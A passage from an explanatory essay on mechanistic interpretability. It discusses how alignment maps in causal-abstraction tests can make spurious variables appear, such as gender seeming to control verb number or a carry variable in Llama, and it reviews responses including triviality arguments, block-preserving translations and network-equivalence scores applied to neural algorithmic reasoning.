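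The restriction to linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, linear maps will miss it and the correct algorithm may fail the test. Non-linear maps can catch such cases, but they also let wrong algorithms pass, and there is no principled limit on how complex the maps can be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers argued for years about a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read information from activations, without settling it.

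It is unclear how serious the first risk is. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence as vectors no linear map can separate, with each vector's direction encoding a symbol and its length encoding the symbol's position. They also write that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. The cosines and sines of the number helix lie along fixed directions, so a linear map can extract them, although Sutter and colleagues cite the helix as evidence of non-linear storage.

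The second risk also affects linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one variable. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

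Suppose the original model stores grammatical number as n, which is −1 for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, and the new neuron stores gender as g, which is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Rotating these two coordinates by 45° gives u = n + g and v = n − g, up to a constant factor.

| | n | g | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man (base) | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| The woman (source) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
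| The man with u from "the woman" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Swapping u makes n positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are". Gender therefore seems to control the verb's number, although the model never uses the gender neuron. If g took only the values −1 and 1, the swap would raise n only to 0, but a linear map that also stretches the coordinates could raise it further.

*Parasite Features* proves that this is possible whenever one direction separates the inputs by some property, another direction controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread. The theorem covers all invertible linear maps, and a version with stricter conditions covers rotations. The spurious link between gender and verb number also appeared in a trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

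Addition in Llama 3.1 8B is a more worrying case. A published benchmark proposed that the model uses a carry variable, which should be 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. Putting the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using only rotations had failed to find such a variable, but adding a linear transformation of just two rotated coordinates produced one that passed this test with high accuracy.

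The two coordinates contained two perpendicular directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. Removing both from the model's activations reduced its accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly uses them, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The intervention was also probably changing a finished sum, since the variable worked best in layer 20 and Feucht and colleagues found that the same model does most of its addition in layer 18.

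### An old argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers have discussed this problem before. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves through a fixed set of states. A rock, for example, is in a slightly different physical state at every moment, so one can label its first state as the machine's first state, its second as the machine's second, and so on. John Searle wrote in 1992 that, by the same standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. These are called triviality arguments because, on these arguments, implementing a program is trivial.

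The usual reply, developed by David Chalmers, is that an object's parts must correspond to the parts of the computation, and changing one part must affect the others as the computation requires. Labelling one sequence of states is therefore not enough, and the rock fails the test. But interchange interventions test exactly this kind of correspondence, and every network passes them when the alignment maps are unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem about alignment maps as a stronger triviality argument.

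They accept its conclusion. In their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after some permitted translation of the network's variables. If every translation is permitted, nearly every network implements every algorithm that solves its task, but most claims that a network implements an algorithm in this sense explain very little.

One of their examples shows that even a simple translation can make it doubtful which algorithm a network implements. One Boolean circuit solves the task with two pairs by computing B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, and then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Another circuit computes B₁ and then gets the answer directly from all four inputs, without ever comparing the second pair. B₂ can still be recovered easily from this circuit, because it is 1 exactly when B₁ equals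 the answer. Translated in this way, the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm. But changing B₁ alone in the translated version requires replacing the rule that computes the answer in the second circuit itself, not just overwriting a bit.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identified which translations always avoid this problem. They divide a network's coordinates into blocks, one for each variable. Any invertible change within a block is safe, and so is moving coordinates to new positions while keeping track of their blocks. Every other translation breaks at least one causal abstraction. For example, replacing the bits x₁ and x₂ with x₁ XOR x₂ and x₂ turns the instruction "set x₁ to 0" into "copy the second bit into the first". This result is a reason to forbid maps that mix variables, but it applies only once someone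 has decided which coordinates belong together.

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a translation by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs and after further training. For example, a child who uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, because only the symbols have changed. A translation that works only for the inputs used to find it can't be used to make such predictions. The maps for the random Pythia models fail this test as soon as the names change.

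### Prediction and control

On a pragmatic view, it doesn't matter how many explanations fit, as long as the chosen one predicts what the network does and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

The carry variable in Llama shows the limit of this view. Changing the variable can lower the model's answers by 10, but addition still works without it, which we would not expect if the model relied on the variable to add. The ability to control a network's output through a variable is therefore a reasonable standard for steering the network, but a poor one for deciding whether it carries out an algorithm's steps.

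For readers who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect. Preferring the smallest subnetwork is less convincing, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments this preference for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

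### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another response is to ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm a network uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Interpretations that differ only in ways no implementation could reveal, such as swapping the names of 0 and 1, therefore count as equivalent.

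One way to estimate the equivalence of two networks is to make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The score is near 1 if a network's own variants are closer only about half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

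Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it in RASP, compiled them into transformers, and generated 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and the other two count to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar the methods were. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different subnetworks.

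The method requires knowing which parts of a network are unimportant. For the language models, this information came from earlier subnetwork analyses, which may not be unique either. The method also measures similarity linearly, so it assumes one side of the dilemma. But it would suit NAR well, because researchers can compile the reference algorithm into many networks and compare a trained network with all of them.

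### What knowing the training algorithm adds

In NAR, researchers start with a named candidate algorithm. This helps because most candidates fail when the maps are simple. In the second XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, only four of 56 formulas fitted, so a perfect fit for a formula chosen in advance would have been informative. But training a network on an algorithm doesn't establish that the network learned that algorithm. The sorting network trained on insertion sort often reached its answer ten steps before insertion sort did. A fair test would also try a rival algorithm, such as comparing all pairs at once, with the same kind of map and the same amount of fitting. It would include an untrained network as well, to show how much of the fit could come from the map alone.

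Hints narrow the choice of algorithm and also the choice of map from node vectors to the algorithm's variables. A hint decoder is trained together with the network, so it provides a candidate map before anyone looks for one. Testing that map would still require interventions, because a decoder can read information that the network doesn't use. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova fixed the states of their discrete networks in advance and training had to use them, so the map couldn't be tailored to the trained network.

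A GNN applies the same weights at every node and in every round, which suggests a further restriction on the alignment map. It should also be the same everywhere and should read each node's vector separately. In the terms of Zaghw and colleagues, each node is a block, and multiplying its stored distance by 7 is a harmless change within the block. A map of this kind can't use the activations of the whole graph to look up the answer. The restriction isn't a complete safeguard, because after many rounds a single node's vector may contain a great deal of information about the rest of the graph.

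NAR also has an unlimited supply of larger inputs, unlike XOR. XOR has only four inputs, so no further input can distinguish two explanations that fit all of them. With shortest paths, researchers could fit a map on graphs of 16 nodes and then test it by swapping distances in chains of several hundred nodes. A map that had memorised the small graphs would fail this test, as would a wrong algorithm that differed from the right one only on long routes.

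The choice is narrowest in the sparse Bellman-Ford networks, where the ten connections that MINAR found leave only one number per node and little freedom except its scale. Yet even an exact Bellman-Ford network also fits breadth-first search. If a node counts as "reached" when its distance is below the number that stands for infinity, then it is reached after a step exactly when it or one of its neighbours was reached before the step, which is the rule of breadth-first search. Interchange interventions on this two-valued variable would match perfectly. The two descriptions don't conflict, because breadth-first search just leaves out the edge lengths, but a perfect alignment with it would not show that a network ignores them.
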